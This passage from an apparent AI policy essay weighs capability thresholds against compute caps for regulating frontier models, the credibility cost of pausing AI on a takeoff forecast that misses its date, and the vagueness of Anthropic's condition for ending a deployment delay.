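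A law would give the decision to a regulator, but the decision would still be hard. Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities over limits on computing power, but Diario TI notes that his essay proposes no specific values. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe, but a cap would also slow harmless research. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over its judgement under any procedure because risk assessment is still too immature to settle them.

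### What a failed forecast costs

Ord's worry about a widely quoted year passing uneventfully applies even more to a pause based on a forecast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A government that halted AI for all of 2027 because of the scenario might run out of patience just as the danger arrived.

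Suppose there is a 15% chance of a later fast takeoff, in which an effective response would prevent a loss of 100. If a failed forecast lowers the chance of such a response from 50% to 30%, it adds an average loss of 3. That is small beside the loss of 40 from a halt, but three times the loss of 1 from the earlier contingency plan. So people who take small precautions should avoid tying them to a dramatic prediction. For example, a company that improves its security because theft is a danger at any takeoff speed still has a good reason for doing so if a takeoff predicted for 2027 doesn't happen.

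When a step is costly, the best way for a government to protect its credibility is to publish in advance the probability it is acting on and the conditions for ending the step. If it gives three separate warnings, each with a correctly estimated 30% chance of coming true, there is a 97% chance that at least one will not. The public can accept that only if it knew the odds beforehand. Waiting can also damage credibility, since officials who ignored a 30% risk that came true would struggle to persuade anyone to trust their next judgement.

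Anthropic's condition for ending the delay is vague. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and it will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory.
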